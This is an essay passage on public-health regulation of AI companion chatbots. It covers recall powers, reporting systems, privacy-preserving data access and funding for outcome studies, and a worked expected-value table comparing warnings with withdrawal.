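Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, for treating companion bots as a public health problem. Companies would need approval before launching a new bot, and would have to show that it has safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. For the many bots already in use, Bernstein wants a regulator with the power to order a recall, and considers this the most urgent step.

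In Bernstein's account, most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because companies know the regulator could force them to act. No American agency has that power over companion bots. The FDA regulates software as a medical device only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose, and most companion apps are sold as entertainment or companionship. Bernstein would base that decision on a product's effect on health, whatever its maker intended.

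The brief also reinterprets some proposed bans as recalls. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would stop minors from using bots that simulate human relationships. Bernstein argues that this would remove one unsafe design from one group of users, and that a company could offer them a safer bot instead. On this view, the company would have to prove that its redesigned bot was safe.

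Software makes some interventions easier. A car maker can now fix certain faults with a remote update, and a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature for every user overnight. But a regulator that orders a recall should also require the company to keep the old version and the record of who used it, so that the update does not destroy evidence.

The proposal is easiest to defend for failures that testers can reproduce, such as a bot that encourages self-harm, and harder to apply to slow harms. Trials lasting a few weeks have found small or no average effects on adults, and studies of children are scarce, so Bernstein's claim that AI companions actively make the loneliness epidemic worse goes further than the evidence. A company would also struggle to prove that its bot does not disrupt a child's social development. Even the one-year study of depression that Parikh and colleagues outlined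 would need more than 16,000 adolescents.

Bernstein replies that delay has a downside too, because everyone who uses the product in the meantime becomes a test subject. Withdrawing a bot while the company tests it on a limited number of people would at least expose fewer people. This argument seems reasonable for children, who have more years of use ahead and less say in the matter. It is weaker for adults, who may knowingly accept an uncertain risk.

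Bernstein also answers some practical objections. If companies moved abroad, Apple and Google could remove their apps from American stores. Some children would get around age checks, but the aim is to change what most companies do, which doesn't require perfect compliance.

### Who should receive the reports

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models already in use. One lesson he draws from drug safety is that a regulator can run the reporting system itself instead of leaving it to the AI provider, which might be reluctant to pass on bad news. His argument concerns dangerous capabilities, but it applies at least as well to slow harms, where each company could honestly regard its own few reports as noise. A regulator could combine the reports about every chatbot and see a pattern sooner.

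Reports of slow harm would still be rare whoever received them, so a regulator would learn more if it also collected figures on use. Ansari rates the technology for 15 of the 20 methods as already in commercial use, including counting how much each customer uses a model and tying requests to an identified account. Companies built these systems to bill customers and prevent abuse, but the systems could also supply the usage figures needed to study slow harm. However, the ratings assume that the company cooperates, and they would not cover someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer, since no company would see that use.

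Ansari takes a second lesson from aviation, where accident investigators are separate from both the airlines and the regulator, and where people can report mistakes without adding to their legal liability. Such protection matters because a company that studies whether its chatbot harms people may produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself, so its lawyers might reasonably advise against the study. Lawmakers could protect reports made in good faith, or require every company to do the same study so that none is worse off for having looked. The protection should probably not cover a company that found harm and carried on regardless.

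### Access to company data

A common objection to monitoring after release is that it would burden companies with collecting new data. Bernstein answers that companies already collect such data for advertising and to train their models, so the issue is whether they must share it. This is mostly true of data on use, but most data on harm would have to come from surveys and tests.

Outside researchers currently depend on what companies choose to release. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American regulators see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines, including for research on mental well-being. This access covers a chatbot only if it counts as one of those services. The general-purpose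 AI code also provides for outside experts to test models, but testing a model can't show what happened to the people who used it.

Privacy is a serious obstacle. Ansari argues that inspecting individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether privacy laws would allow it. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and some might stop asking for help if they thought an official could read their messages.

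Fortunately, researchers studying slow harm would not usually need the messages. They could proceed roughly as follows:

1. Volunteers agree to answer health surveys for several years and to release their usage records.
2. The company sends each volunteer's daily minutes and model versions to an independent data centre, under a code number.
3. The survey team sends the health answers to the same centre, under the same code number.
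4. Researchers analyse the combined records on the centre's computers and take away only summary tables.

The company would not learn who was depressed, and the researchers would not read any conversations. A detailed pattern of late-night use might still identify someone, even without a name. If researchers needed to know how often a chatbot flattered its users, software on the company's computers could score the conversations and pass on only the scores. Ansari describes secure hardware that could verify this kind of work while keeping queries private, but says the legal framework for requiring it does not yet exist.

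Monitoring would also need funding. A levy of one cent a month for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would raise about $144 million a year. If following one volunteer cost $500 a year, a study of 40,000 people would use $20 million of that. An independent body could choose the researchers, which would avoid some of the doubts about the German and Austrian painkiller study that six drug companies funded.

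### False alarms and lost benefits

Withdrawing a useful product can also harm people. Onakpoya and colleagues count the loss of effective drugs and of public confidence among the costs of withdrawal. They also note that critics have accused the European regulator of being too cautious. For companion bots, Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of participants said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These participants might have recovered without it, but a regulator could not simply ignore them. Bernstein also notes that some adults were very distressed when a company changed the personality of their AI companion.

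A regulator could weigh these costs by asking how likely a harm must be before each response is worthwhile. Suppose a companion app prevents 500 cases of depression a year, and a new signal suggests that it may also cause 2,000. Suppose a warning with time limits would prevent half of any harm and lose a tenth of the benefit, while a withdrawal would end both. If p is the probability that the harm is real, the expected results are:

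| Response | Cases prevented if the harm is real | Benefit lost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning and time limits | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000p − 50 |
| Withdrawal | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000p − 500 |

The warning is better than doing nothing once p is above 5%. Withdrawal is better than the warning only when 2,000p − 500 is greater than 1,000p − 50, so p must be above 45%. With these invented numbers, a regulator should act well before it has proof, but should start with a warning. If regulators could only leave a product alone or withdraw it, they would have to wait until p reached 25% to act.

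Real decisions are harder because nobody knows these figures precisely. Some users of a withdrawn app would move to another that might be worse. Frequent false warnings could also lead people to ignore the next one. A monitoring system should measure benefits as well as harms, because the regulator needs both figures.

With software, a regulator could also test whether the restriction helps by first ordering it for a random half of adult accounts, much like using a holdout group. This would be acceptable only if the suspected harm was not severe enough to require immediate action for everyone. If the restricted group did no better, the regulator could lift the restriction, or continue the comparison if it suspected a slower harm.
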